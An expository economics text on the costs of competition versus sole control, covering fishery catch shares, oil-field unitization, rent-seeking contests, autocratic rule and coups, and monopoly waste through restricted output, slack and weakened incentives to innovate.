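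The size of the cap on the total catch probably matters most for the fish. Shares do more to stop fishermen from wasting money competing to catch them. A sole owner would decide both how many fish to catch and who caught them, but in these fisheries a regulator set the cap and the shareholders mostly decided who did the fishing.

### Where the waste went

Fishermen who sold their halibut quota still had their boats, and many of the vessels that left the halibut and sablefish fisheries moved into other ones, where they could add to the competition. Shrinking one fleet saves less than it appears to if the same boats crowd out other fishermen elsewhere.

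In 2010, New England introduced catch shares for its groundfish and allocated them to groups of vessels called sectors. Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2016), in *Spillovers in regional fisheries management*, found that sector members then caught more fish in the neighbouring Mid-Atlantic region, in fisheries that used similar gear and sold to similar buyers. An earlier analysis by Cunningham (2012), *A Policy Impact Analysis of New England Groundfish Sectors and Effort Redirection*, found that the extra fishing did not push Mid-Atlantic fisheries close to their capacity limits but could reduce profits there. Any harm to those fisheries should be counted against New England's gains. Catch shares do not always displace fishing, however. In Alaska, boats moved between fisheries after some catch-share programmes but not others.

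A race can also continue among people the shares do not cover. Alaska's 1995 programme left out charter boats, which take paying anglers out for halibut. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council reports that their catch in south-east Alaska stayed above an official guideline from 2007 to 2010, despite tighter rules. In 2011 regulators limited each angler to one halibut a day, no longer than 37 inches, and the catch dropped to 44 percent of the guideline. This central rule overcorrected for the excess fishing that competition had produced. Regulators also limited the number of charter businesses that year, and in 2014 they introduced a plan that gives the charter fleet a percentage of the combined catch limit.

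Individual quotas also tempt fishermen to discard fish. A fisherman who may land only ten tonnes can earn more by throwing back small or damaged fish and filling his quota with better ones. Fish that die this way are wasted and may not appear in the catch records. Off the Pacific coast, however, discarding of overfished rockfish was rampant before catch shares and rare afterwards, because observers on board counted discards against each vessel's quota. *Fair Shares*, an April 2026 report from the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems at a Vermont law school, cites an average fall of 31 percent in discards of unwanted species within five years of the switch to catch shares. It also says that evidence of significant ecological benefits remains limited. The effect on discards probably depends on monitoring, and observers cost money.

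Some of the waste can come before a programme starts. If regulators will hand out shares according to past catches, people have a reason to fish harder while the rules are under discussion, much as settlers raced for titles to land. Szymkowiak and colleagues left the years before 1992 out of their halibut baseline for this reason. Regulators can guard against the problem by using a qualifying period that has already passed. The council chose individual quotas in December 1991 but looked at fishing between 1988 and 1990, so extra trips in 1992 could not earn anyone a larger share. Birkenbach and colleagues think any such effects in their 39 fisheries were probably small, because earlier regulations had left fleets little room to expand.

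Halibut quota was unevenly spread from the start. *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* reports that by November 1995, 451 people held 62 percent of it, while the 3,048 smallest holders together had less than 11 percent. By 2014, the number of holders had fallen by 44 percent. More owners also stayed ashore, and the share of halibut caught by skippers they hired rose from 13 percent in 1995 to 38 percent in 2014. Earlier research suggests that the shareholder typically takes 50 to 60 percent of the revenue in such deals.

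Much of this is a transfer. The first shareholders received their quota free and could sell it to newcomers, who have to pay for access that used to cost much less. Several thousand crew jobs probably disappeared, which counts fully as a saving only if those people found equally productive work. Small communities on the Gulf of Alaska also lost quota, and from 2004 the council allowed 42 of them to buy some back through non-profit organizations.

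Regulators may be able to get the benefits of individual quotas without so much concentration. Liu, Pincinato and colleagues (2024) studied coastal groundfish boats in Norway, where the rules strictly limit quota transfers. They compared two similar groups of boats under different management and found that individual quotas still raised productivity and the prices of some of the main species.

### Oil fields under one operator

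The case for a single controller is stronger for oil. American law traditionally gave oil from a shared reservoir to whoever brought it to the surface, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land. Each landowner therefore had a reason to drill more wells and pump quickly. Rapid pumping can use up the pressure that pushes oil towards the wells, so rivals may leave oil underground that slower pumping would have recovered.

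The remedy is unitization, which centralizes control of the whole reservoir in one firm. The other owners keep their claims and receive shares of the profit under a formula they have negotiated. The firm can choose the best places for wells and maintain the reservoir's pressure, and a unit can produce two to five times as much oil as unregulated rivals would.

Owners were slow to agree on units covering a whole oil reservoir, even though they had much to gain. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, studied oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and on federal land in Wyoming between 1948 and 1975. As late as 1975, such units produced only 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 percent of Texas's.

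The difficulty is dividing the profits. Suppose two owners would earn $30 million each by competing, or $100 million together as a unit. An equal split would give each of them $20 million more. But if one expects $60 million from competing because she believes her land has most of the oil, and the other expects $50 million, no division of the $100 million will satisfy them both. The experiments in *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* also suggest that imperfect information undermines these agreements. Owners would probably agree more easily before drilling, when nobody knows whose land is best.

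Fields with both oil and gas are even harder to unitize, because one owner may want to sell the gas now while a neighbour needs its pressure to push out the oil. *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) examines why voluntary unitization may fail in such fields.

Even an agreement to unitize an oil field can create new waste. In *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, Mohan and Goorha (2011) argue that because no contract can cover every future decision, unitization can lead to an anticommons, in which several parties can each block the use of a resource and too little of it gets used. They conclude that unitization is not always better than competition. Owners who hesitate to sign may therefore have a good reason.

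States have also tried weaker controls. Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, examine prorationing, which caps a field's output and divides it among producers. This resembles catch shares, but its effect depends on how the cap is divided. If each well receives an allowance, an owner can get a larger share by drilling another well, so the cap encourages the wasteful drilling it was meant to prevent. A fixed share for each owner would avoid this problem, though it would not put the wells in the best places.

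Central control could therefore save more in oil than in most fisheries, but it is also harder to achieve. A large $R$ in the ledger does not help if the owners can't agree on who gets it. A government could force them into a unit, but it might choose an unfair formula or a bad operator.

### Commons that users ran themselves

Some groups do agree without a sole owner or a regulator. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990), including Swiss mountain pastures and Spanish irrigation canals that communities had managed for centuries. One of her more recent cases was the fishery at Alanya, Turkey, where about 100 local fishers had fought over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they began to draw lots for starting places each September. Each fisher then moved to the next place every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones.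 Cheating was easy to spot because anyone who took the wrong place would meet the person whose turn it was.

Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits roughly match what they contribute.
- Most of the users can take part in changing the rules.
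- The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
- Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Outside governments respect the users' right to organize.
- In larger systems, local groups operate within wider ones.

She didn't claim to have proved that all eight were necessary. Her cases also can't show how often users succeed, because she chose them to learn why some arrangements last and others fail. Two other Turkish fisheries she described, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, never solved the problem. Still, the successes refute the idea that people who share a resource must either ruin it or hand it to one owner.

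Oil owners did not meet several of these conditions. They often disagreed about what each tract was worth, and therefore about what share would be proportionate. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contracting and the Commons* notes that Libecap and Ostrom, who studied very different resources, both found that success depended on the group's makeup, the information its members had and whether their shares were proportionate.

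Fisheries and oil fields also differ in how much central direction they need. At Alanya, a list of fishing places and a daily rotation were enough, and each crew could otherwise fish as it liked. Oil owners can't take turns with a reservoir. The best plan for the whole field may put no wells on some owners' land, and those owners have to trust that they will still get paid under the formula.

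## The cost of winning and keeping sole control

Rivals who can't agree on how to share the gains from a single controller, as oil owners often couldn't, may compete to become the controller. They then stop racing for the resource itself, but they spend money and effort on winning control.

### What firms pay to become monopolists

Economists noticed this cost because their estimates of the harm from monopoly looked too small. By the mid-1960s several had tried to measure deadweight loss, and one estimate for the United States was 0.07 percent of national product. Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008) starts from the puzzle that practices economists condemned seemed to do almost no harm.

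Tullock argued that the estimates left out what firms spend to get a monopoly. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) illustrates this with a firm that would earn $100 more if its competitors disappeared, and that can drive them out by spending $99. The firm spends the money, and its accounts, properly kept, show a profit of only $1, so anyone who looks for monopoly in company profits will find almost nothing. Tullock compared monopoly to theft, where the thief's gain is a transfer but thieves buy tools and their victims buy locks. Consumers may likewise spend money to block a monopoly.

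The economist Anne Krueger introduced the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She studied countries that restricted imports, where a licence let its holder buy goods at the world price and sell them at home for much more. Some governments gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, so firms that already had idle machines built more factories. Others divided licences among all the wholesalers who applied, so many firms that were too small to be efficient stayed in business. Where officials decided case by case, firms paid for trips to the capital, hired the officials' relatives or offered bribes.

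Bribes can cause waste even though the official gains what the firm loses. They make government jobs more attractive, and Krueger pointed out that people will then spend years getting the right qualifications, or stay unemployed while they try for a post.

She estimated that rents in India were worth 14.6 billion rupees in 1964, or 7.3 percent of national income, with about 70 percent coming from import licences. For Turkey, she had prices for goods that made up about 10 percent of imports in 1968. These goods cost 1,443 million lira to bring into the country, including duties, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing the wholesalers a 50 percent markup, she attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences. Extending this estimate to all imports gave rents of about 15 percent of national product.

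These figures measure the value of the licences and other privileges, which is an upper limit on what people spent to get them, as Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) stresses. In Krueger's model the two amounts are equal, because people leave farming to seek licences until doing so pays no better than farm work. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) makes the same assumption, also counts controls on capital and labour markets, and estimates the total at 30 to 45 percent of India's national product for 1980–81.

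The legal scholar Richard Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, applied the assumption of full spending to the United States. He reasoned that anyone can try to become a monopolist, so firms keep spending until the expected profit from trying is zero. If ten firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000, and together they spend its full value. The winner still looks very profitable, and most of the cost is hard to see because the losers bear it, for example in a failed lobbying campaign or an unsuccessful application for a bank charter.

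Airlines were one of Posner's main examples. He collected estimates showing that American regulators kept fares an average of about 66 percent above the competitive level, yet the airlines' profits seemed no higher than normal. The airlines had spent the extra revenue on better service to compete for passengers. Posner put the total loss at 20 percent of the industry's revenue, two-thirds of it from this kind of spending and one-third from deadweight loss. He conceded that passengers got some benefit from the service, though less than it cost. Across the whole economy, he thought regulation that raised prices might cost about 2 percent of national product. He called his estimates crude, and he defended the assumption that firms spend all the extra revenue this way mainly as a standard one that seemed reasonable until there was better evidence.

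### Why lobbyists spend so little

Tullock's own doubts about that assumption came partly from American politics, where interest groups seemed to spend far too little. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder 2002) found the same puzzle three decades later. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. Most of that spending covered the cost of production and was not rent, but even a 1 percent profit would be about a hundred times what the industry gave. Legal limits don't explain the gap, since only 4 percent of the contributions that firms, unions and other groups made to congressional candidates through their political committees were at or near the maximum.

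Forty percent of the 500 largest American companies did not even have a political committee, which would be surprising if small contributions bought a great deal. Ansolabehere and his co-authors think that contributions mostly don't buy policy. Only about one in four earlier studies found support for the claim that they buy legislators' votes, and most of the money came from individuals, who gave about $115 on average. If they are right, campaign contributions are a poor guide to what rivals would spend when spending does decide who wins. Contributions also don't include spending on lobbyists and lawyers.

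*Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) develops two explanations that Tullock proposed. One is that interest groups have trouble getting their members to pay. Suppose two groups of 100 people each want opposite policies, and each person would gain $10,000 if their side won. If each group acted as one, it would be competing for $1 million, and the two groups would spend $500,000 in total. But if everyone decides separately how much to give, each person considers only their own $10,000, and the two groups spend $5,000 in total.

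The other explanation is that voters punish politicians for obvious favours. A government that wants to reward bus drivers may not dare to raise their pay, so it runs nearly empty buses to create more jobs for drivers. The drivers gain less this way than they would from a direct payment that cost the same, so people spend less on competing for the favour. But taxpayers also pay for the empty buses. Spending on lobbying can therefore be low while a lot of money is wasted elsewhere.

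Neither restraint works as well in an autocracy. Someone who wants to become dictator is competing for a personal prize, so free-riding doesn't weaken his effort, and once in power he can reward supporters openly. Hillman and Ursprung therefore expect rent-seeking in autocracies to be closer to what the models of individual rivals predict. They also cite experiments in which people spent more than the prize was worth.

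Competition for sole control of an industry or a country probably uses up more of the prize's value than American campaign contributions suggest. How much more is uncertain, partly because governments that grant privileges have little reason to collect the data.

### A contest for the whole fishery

The example fishery yields a rent of 1,600 thousand dollars a year under a sole owner and 1,422 with two competing fleets. Suppose the government will give the whole fishery to one of the two fleets, and each can improve its chances by lobbying. Under the contest formula, they spend half the prize between them, which leaves 800. Each fleet can then expect 400, compared with the 711 it earned before. Each still lobbies, because if it stayed out, its rival would win the whole fishery with almost no spending.

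The result is the same if the government awards the fishery permanently. At an interest rate of 5 percent, permanent ownership is worth 32,000 today. The rivals spend 16,000 trying to win it, which is equivalent to losing 800 every year.

| Rivals | Rent kept if all of them fish | Rent left after a contest for sole ownership | Highest contest cost at which sole ownership still breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
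| Two | 1,422 | 800 | 178 |
| Three | 1,200 | 533 | 400 |
| Nine | 576 | 178 | 1,024 |

With $n$ rivals, the contest leaves $1600/n$, while competing fleets keep $6400n/(n+1)^2$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{(n+1)^2}{4n^2}$$

This is less than one whenever there is more than one rival, and it falls towards a quarter as the number of rivals grows. In this model, a contest for ownership among the same rivals therefore always wastes more than the race to fish, in which the fleets spent too much but did catch fish.

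Centralizing can still preserve more rent if fewer rivals compete for control than competed for the resource. Under open access the 80 boats keep no rent, so even a costly contest between two companies for ownership would save 800. If there are nine fleets but only two can seriously bid for ownership, the contest leaves 800 instead of 576. In some races, such as one to build the first dominant AI, winning gives the winner control, so spending on the race is hard to separate from spending to gain control.

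Rivals can avoid the contest if they agree on an owner, or if they accept a rule that money can't influence. The fishers at Alanya did this on a small scale when they drew lots for starting places. Krueger argued that a country where firms compete for import licences would generally have a higher real income if one importer had a monopoly, because the others would stop spending money to get licences. This works only if firms can't compete to become that importer, and she noted that the government would be openly favouring one group. In an uglier example from Posner, some labour unions admitted only white workers or members' sons, which stopped other people from spending money on getting in.

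A contest also costs little when one side is almost certain to win. If one of the two fishing companies gets nine times as much influence from each dollar as the other, together they spend 18 percent of the prize and keep 1,312, which is still less than the 1,422 they kept as competitors. The stronger company would have to be about 16 times as effective for the contest to leave them as much as competing did.

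Finally, the rivals' spending may go to someone who can use it. In an honest auction, the winner's payment is a transfer to the government. Posner used this argument to support auctioning American television licences. At the time, the government awarded them after hearings where applicants spent heavily to prove they would serve the public interest. He thought heavy penalties could discourage bidders from spending money on rigging the auction. In a contest that is only partly an auction, the useful share of the spending has to be large. The two fishing companies spend 800 and can afford to waste only 178, so at least 78 percent of their spending would have to benefit somebody else.

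These calculations also assume that rivals want only the rent. People who compete for political power often want status and authority as well, which Hillman and Ursprung call "ego rents". If each of the two owners values being in charge of the whole fishery at another 800, they are competing for 2,400 and will spend 1,200 between them, leaving only 400 of the rent. The winner also enjoys being in charge, but other people may not count that as a benefit.

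### Guards, loyalists and coups

The winner then has to keep control. An owner who spends more than 178 a year guarding the fishery would do worse than the two competing fleets, even if gaining control had cost nothing.

Dictators have to guard against both the public and their own subordinates. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on how dictatorships survive, cites an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Most of these threats came from inside the regime, so a ruler can't protect himself just by building a bigger army, because its officers might overthrow him.

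Rulers commonly protect themselves by appointing loyal people instead of capable ones, since a capable subordinate is more likely to betray them. The mistakes of an incompetent minister are a real loss. Rulers also commonly share money with supporters. These payments are mostly transfers, but people will compete to receive them. Protecting a ruler in one way can also expose him in another. Money that goes to loyalists is no longer available for the police, and a ruler who executes his opponents risks harsher treatment if he ever loses power.

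Egorov and Sonin also note that many dictatorships are less centralized than they look. Some consist of factions that can't defeat one another, and the ruler has to keep them in balance. Even with one person in charge of such a regime, competition for its resources continues inside the government.

### Olson's stationary bandit

A ruler who taxes heavily can still be better than no ruler. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) gives an example from China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he had defeated.

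Olson argued that a roving bandit takes all he can, because he will soon be gone and other bandits will take whatever he leaves. People who expect this produce very little. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and keeps other thieves out, can collect more over time if he takes only part of what people earn. They then have a reason to work and invest, and he has a reason to protect them. He is much like a fishery's secure sole owner.

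A ruler's interest in the country's prosperity is limited by his share of it. If he collects a third of national income, he gains $1 when that income rises by $3. He will therefore keep spending on roads and police only as long as the last dollar adds at least $3 to national income, although the country would gain from any spending that added more than $1 per dollar spent. He also raises taxes until any further increase would shrink the economy so much that he collected less.

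McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a ruling majority whose members also earn money in the market will take less than an autocrat does, because high taxes reduce the members' own earnings as well as the revenue they control. But much narrower interests can also govern democracies. Olson calculated that a lobby whose members receive 1 percent of national income has reason to keep seeking favours until the damage to the economy is a hundred times its gain. So the stationary bandit compares well with many roving ones, badly with a broad majority, and possibly quite well with a government run by small lobbies.

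Olson's argument also holds only if the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose a mill is worth $1 million and pays $100,000 a year in tax. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a perfectly secure ruler values that tax at $2 million, so he leaves the mill alone. For a ruler who faces more than about a 5 percent chance of overthrow each year, the future tax is worth less than $1 million, and he gains more by seizing the mill. A ruler who expects to fall soon therefore has the incentives of a roving bandit. He can promise not to take anything, but no court can hold him to it, and owners who doubt his promise will invest less even if he means to keep it.

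Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that security may not be enough, because rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have been maximizing their personal power instead of their revenue. A ruler with a whole country to lose may also resist reforms more fiercely than a bandit would, for fear that richer and freer subjects will overthrow him. Olson did not think that autocrats cared only about money, and he blamed most of the harm they do on their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. But a ruler who is threatened by reform may care little about a larger tax base.

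### Succession

Even a ruler safe from overthrow eventually dies, and absolute power makes succession hard to arrange. Olson pointed out that anyone with enough independent power to install the next ruler could also remove the present one. Dictators therefore have reason to prevent anyone from holding such power, and their subjects often don't know who will take over. He thought this problem helped explain why hereditary monarchy was so common, although a king's son is very unlikely to be the best person for the job. An obvious heir makes a fight over the succession less likely, and a king who cares about his heir has a reason to consider how the country will fare after his death.

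Autocracies have a poor record of succession. Egorov and Sonin report that new authoritarian leaders usually come to power by overthrowing the previous one. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected property and contracts. He wrote that poor countries have sometimes grown very fast under a strong dictator, but only for one or two rulers' reigns. Both claims rest on his reading of history, not a statistical test. Well-organized ruling parties are a partial exception. Some have replaced their leaders regularly, but the leader's power in such a system depends partly on the party.

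Rivals who can't defeat one another sometimes give up on sole control. Olson explained the English settlement of 1689 this way. After decades of damaging conflict, no group was strong enough to rule the others, so they accepted a Parliament that included them all, with independent courts and a Bill of Rights to protect each group from the rest. He thought evenly matched rivals would be more likely to divide a country into small autocracies if each had its own territory, but the English groups were too intermingled for that. Being evenly matched also gave them more to gain from a truce, since equally strong rivals waste the most when they fight.

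## How a secure monopolist wastes: restricted output, slack and neglect

Once a sole owner has secure control, spending on the race and on the contest for control can stop. But the owner may still waste value by restricting output to raise prices, letting costs drift up, or failing to improve. The fishery example left out these problems by fixing the price of fish and the cost of a boat.

### Restricted output

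Suppose $100 - P$ thousand households would subscribe to an internet service at a price of $P$ dollars a month, and each costs $20 a month to serve. Competing providers would push the price down to $20, and 80,000 households would subscribe. A sole provider earns most by charging $60 and serving 40,000. Its profit of $1.6 million a month is a transfer from its customers. The other 40,000 households that would have subscribed at $20 go without a service worth between $20 and $60 a month to them. They lose $20 each on average, or $800,000 a month, and nobody gains it. On a graph of price against quantity, this deadweight loss is a triangle with an area of half the price increase times the lost sales.

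The fishery's sole owner also stopped at half the competitive number, but that prevented waste because each additional boat would have taken fish from the others. An additional subscriber takes nothing from the other subscribers, so stopping at 40,000 causes waste.

Let $m$ be the markup as a share of the price, and let $e$ be the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. For a small markup, the loss is about

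$$\frac{1}{2}\,e\,m^2 \times \text{sales}$$

Halving the markup therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. If $e$ is 1, a 10 percent markup wastes only 0.5 percent of sales. This is largely why Arnold Harberger's 1954 estimate for the United States, which puzzled Tullock, was so small. Harberger inferred markups from manufacturing profits in the 1920s and assumed that $e$ was 1. He put the cost of monopoly at "no more than a thirteenth of a per cent" of national income, as quoted in *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs* (Schmitz 2012).

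But a monopolist wouldn't stop at a 10 percent markup if $e$ were 1, because raising the price further would reduce its costs without changing its revenue. A firm that maximizes profit chooses a markup of $1/e$, so a firm with a 10 percent markup should face an $e$ of 10, and the loss is then 5 percent of its sales. Keith Cowling and Dennis Mueller made this correction in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power* (1978) and found much larger losses than Harberger had.

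Recent estimates are larger still. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, calculated that removing all markups would make the American economy about 15 percent more productive, or between 10 and 25 percent depending on the markup data. Much of the difference comes from having data on individual firms, whereas Harberger had only industry averages, which hide differences in markups between rivals. If one firm charges 50 percent above cost and its rival 5 percent, some customers buy from the rival even though the first firm could serve them at lower cost. Markups also distort what firms buy from one another, and allowing for this almost tripled the estimated loss.

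Edmond, Midrigan and Xu (2018), in *How Costly Are Markups?*, estimated that removing markup distortions would be worth as much to consumers as a 6.6 percent rise in consumption, or 18.9 percent if markups are as high as those of large listed companies. About three-quarters of the 6.6 percent comes from the overall level of markups, which acts like a tax on everything. In the published version (2023), they again found that the costs can be large. Pellegrino (2022) put the deadweight loss from oligopoly at about 11.5 percent of total surplus in 2019.

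These estimates depend on markups that nobody observes directly. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) explains that economists often infer a markup from the gap between how much an input contributes to output and its share of revenue, so any mistake about technology looks like market power. Some studies find that markups have risen sharply, while others, sometimes using the same data, find that they have not. Edmond and colleagues calculated an average markup of 25 percent from data that others had used to get 60 percent, because they weighted firms by costs instead of sales. A high markup may also only cover a firm's overheads.

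Customers usually lose much more from market power than society as a whole does, because firms gain part of what customers lose. *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function under Monopolistic Competition from Revenue Data* (2026) estimates that market power in Chile's three largest manufacturing industries in 1996 cost consumers 10 to 15 percent of industry revenue. Firms gained 4 to 11 percent, leaving a net loss of 3 to 6 percent.

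These studies compare an economy of many firms with an ideal one without markups, so they don't directly measure what centralization would do. Both American models imply that the most productive large firms are too small because they hold back output. Baqaee and Farhi attribute about half of American productivity growth from 1997 to 2015 to business moving to firms with high markups. Edmond and colleagues found that taxing large firms to reduce concentration would lower markups but make the economy less productive. Some concentration can therefore help if it moves production to more productive firms. A single seller is a much more extreme case, and the internet provider's deadweight loss is a quarter of all the value its market could create.

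### Resources that run out

A monopolist that sells less oil today still has the oil. Harold Hotelling analyzed the choice of when to sell it in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931). An owner can sell a barrel now and earn interest on the money, or keep the barrel and sell it later. If owners expect the price, after extraction costs, to rise more slowly than the rate of interest, they sell now, which lowers today's price. If they expect it to rise faster, they wait, which raises today's price. Among competing owners with secure title, the price after extraction costs therefore rises at the rate of interest. A monopolist makes the same comparison, but selling another barrel also lowers the price of all its others. Under monopoly, the extra revenue from one more barrel, after that loss and extraction costs, therefore rises at the rate of interest.

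Suppose 75 million barrels of oil can be extracted at no cost and sold in either of two periods, and money in the bank grows by 50% between them. In each period, $q$ million barrels sell at a price of $100 - q$ dollars per barrel.

| Who extracts | Sold first | Sold later | First price | Later price | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing owners with secure title | 50 | 25 | $50 | $75 | 0 |
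| Monopolist | 40 | 35 | $60 | $65 | 1.6% |
| Open access | 75 | 0 | $25 | – | 10% |

The monopolist saves more oil for later than the competing owners do, but it wastes little because people eventually use every barrel. Rushed extraction under open access loses six times as much value as the monopolist's delay, even before counting any unnecessary wells.

Robert Solow remarked in a 1974 lecture that "the monopolist is the conservationist's friend". Whether the delay is wasteful depends on how much weight the future is given. The table discounts later sales at the rate of interest. If later users counted as much as earlier ones, the best plan would be to sell 37.5 million barrels each time, and the monopolist would come closer to that than the competing owners would.

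A monopolist doesn't always extract more slowly. Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that it extracts at the same rate as competing owners if extraction costs nothing and buyers always respond to a 1 percent price rise with the same percentage cut in purchases. But when a resource is plentiful, a monopolist may leave some of it unused for good. If the example started with 150 million barrels, competing owners would sell 80 million and then 70 million. The monopolist would sell only 50 million each time, because selling more would reduce its revenue, leaving 50 million in the ground. The loss would then be 20 percent.

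### Slack

John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". A firm without rivals can give up some of its profit to avoid hard decisions. Harvey Leibenstein named the resulting waste X-inefficiency in 1966. He argued that firms often don't produce at the lowest possible cost, partly because employment contracts can't specify how hard people will work. He cited two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. The less productive refinery then began to improve quickly under new managers, with the same workforce.

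Slack can cost more than restricted output because it raises the cost of everything the firm makes. By Harberger's method, a 10 percent markup may cost society half a percent of sales, but unnecessary costs of 10 percent are a loss on every unit sold.

A monopolist keeps every dollar it saves, but it may still tolerate slack, partly because the people who run a firm are often not its owners, and without a rival the owners can't easily tell what costs should be. George Stigler objected in 1976 that much apparent slack is something people value, such as leisure. If workers take part of a monopoly's profit as an easier job, that benefits them and should not count as waste.

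The iron ore mines around the Great Lakes provide some of the best evidence. For nearly a century, shipping costs had kept foreign ore out of the region's steel mills. When steel production in Europe and North America collapsed in the early 1980s, Brazilian mines began offering ore in Chicago and Cleveland for $12 to $15 a ton less than local mines charged. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) examined how the local mines responded. Output per hour in American iron ore mining, which had changed little during the 1970s, doubled between 1980 and 1987. In Canada, where better data were available, the industry eventually produced 48 percent more from the same combination of labour, materials and equipment than it had in 1981.

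Schmitz checked whether something else could explain this. In Minnesota, improvements within individual mines accounted for at least 73 percent of the growth from 1980 to any later year, and the closure of weak mines for at most 7 percent. There was no major new technology, and investment was unusually low. The biggest change was in how people worked. Machine operators had not been allowed to do simple repairs, and repair workers had been divided into almost 30 job categories and could not do one another's tasks. Machines stood idle while the right person travelled to them. At the largest Minnesota mine, repair workers fell from about half of the workforce to a quarter, while total employment halved and output returned to its earlier level.

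In *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez compared iron ore producers in different parts of the world after steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. Productivity rose sharply in the iron ore industries that came under pressure and changed little in Australia and Brazil, which did not. The Robe River mine in Australia was an exception. New owners took it over in 1986 and abruptly ended restrictive work rules, although the mine was not in crisis, and output per worker tripled. Determined owners can therefore remove slack without a competitive threat, but no other Australian iron ore mine did the same for many years.

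Stigler's objection explains only part of this waste. Schmitz argues that workers who only wanted more free time would have had no reason to also leave expensive machines idle and furnaces burning fuel. He suspects that workers and managers could not agree on how to divide the savings, or did not trust one another to keep an agreement. Oil owners failed to form units for similar reasons, but in the companies Schmitz describes, the disagreement persisted inside each company.

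In his 2012 paper, Schmitz argues that such waste is common, because the rules that insiders use to divide a monopoly's profits also destroy some of them. From 1934 to 1974 the American sugar industry was a legal cartel that gave factories and farmers quotas they generally could not sell. The best places to make sugar changed, but production could not move with them, and he estimates the loss at roughly 20 to 30 percent of industry profits. He also offers what he calls an extremely crude estimate for the whole economy. Industries with strong unions and rigid work rules made up about a quarter of the American economy in 1977, so if slack wasted 20 percent of the value they produced, the loss would have been 5 percent of national output.

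The Great Lakes mines were not a single company, so they show the effect of protection from outsiders, not of sole ownership. Schmitz also studied industries where protection collapsed, and these may have had unusually high slack, because high costs make it easier for cheaper imports to enter. American railways, by contrast, changed their work rules little after deregulation in the 1980s, though he suggests the pressure on them was weaker.

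Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied a milder kind of protection in many more firms. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law covered firms incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. The researchers could therefore compare two New York factories that faced the same local economy, one owned by a Delaware company that the Delaware law protected and the other by an unprotected California company.

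In the protected firms, wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for office staff. Managers closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones. The annual closure rate fell by about two percentage points from 9 percent, and the opening rate fell by about the same amount from 7 percent. The firms did not grow, so their managers seemed to want what Hicks called a quiet life more than a larger firm. The productivity loss was small, with the average protected factory falling just over one place in a ranking of 100. Its return on capital fell by about 0.8 percentage points, but most of that fall disappeared in estimates that allowed factories of different sizes to follow different trends.

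Later work supports the link between competition and slack but questions whether these anti-takeover laws are a good test of it. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* finds that the laws hurt performance only where competition was weak. Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Davidoff Solomon reported in 2017 that the laws had no visible effect on the number of hostile takeovers. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry argued in 2018 that earlier laws and court rulings had already changed how much protection firms had, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The laws also provide little evidence about a true monopolist, since the protected firms still had competitors.

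### Neglected improvement

A monopolist can run its existing business well and still have too little reason to change it. Kenneth Arrow gave the standard argument in 1962. Suppose an invention cuts the internet provider's cost from $20 to $10 per household. A sole provider would lower its price to $55, serve 45,000 households and earn $2.025 million a month, a gain of $425,000. In a competitive market, an outsider with a patent on the invention could charge just under $20, serve all 80,000 households and earn $800,000 a month. If developing the invention cost the equivalent of $600,000 a month, the outsider would develop it but the monopolist wouldn't, even though society would gain.

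The difference is even greater for a new product that replaces an old one. If a new service would earn $2 million a month, a newcomer gains all of it, but the monopolist gains only $400,000 because it gives up the $1.6 million it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect. But business stealing can make the newcomer's incentive too strong. The newcomer would pay up to $2 million a month for the new service, even though $1.6 million of its profit comes from the firm it displaces.

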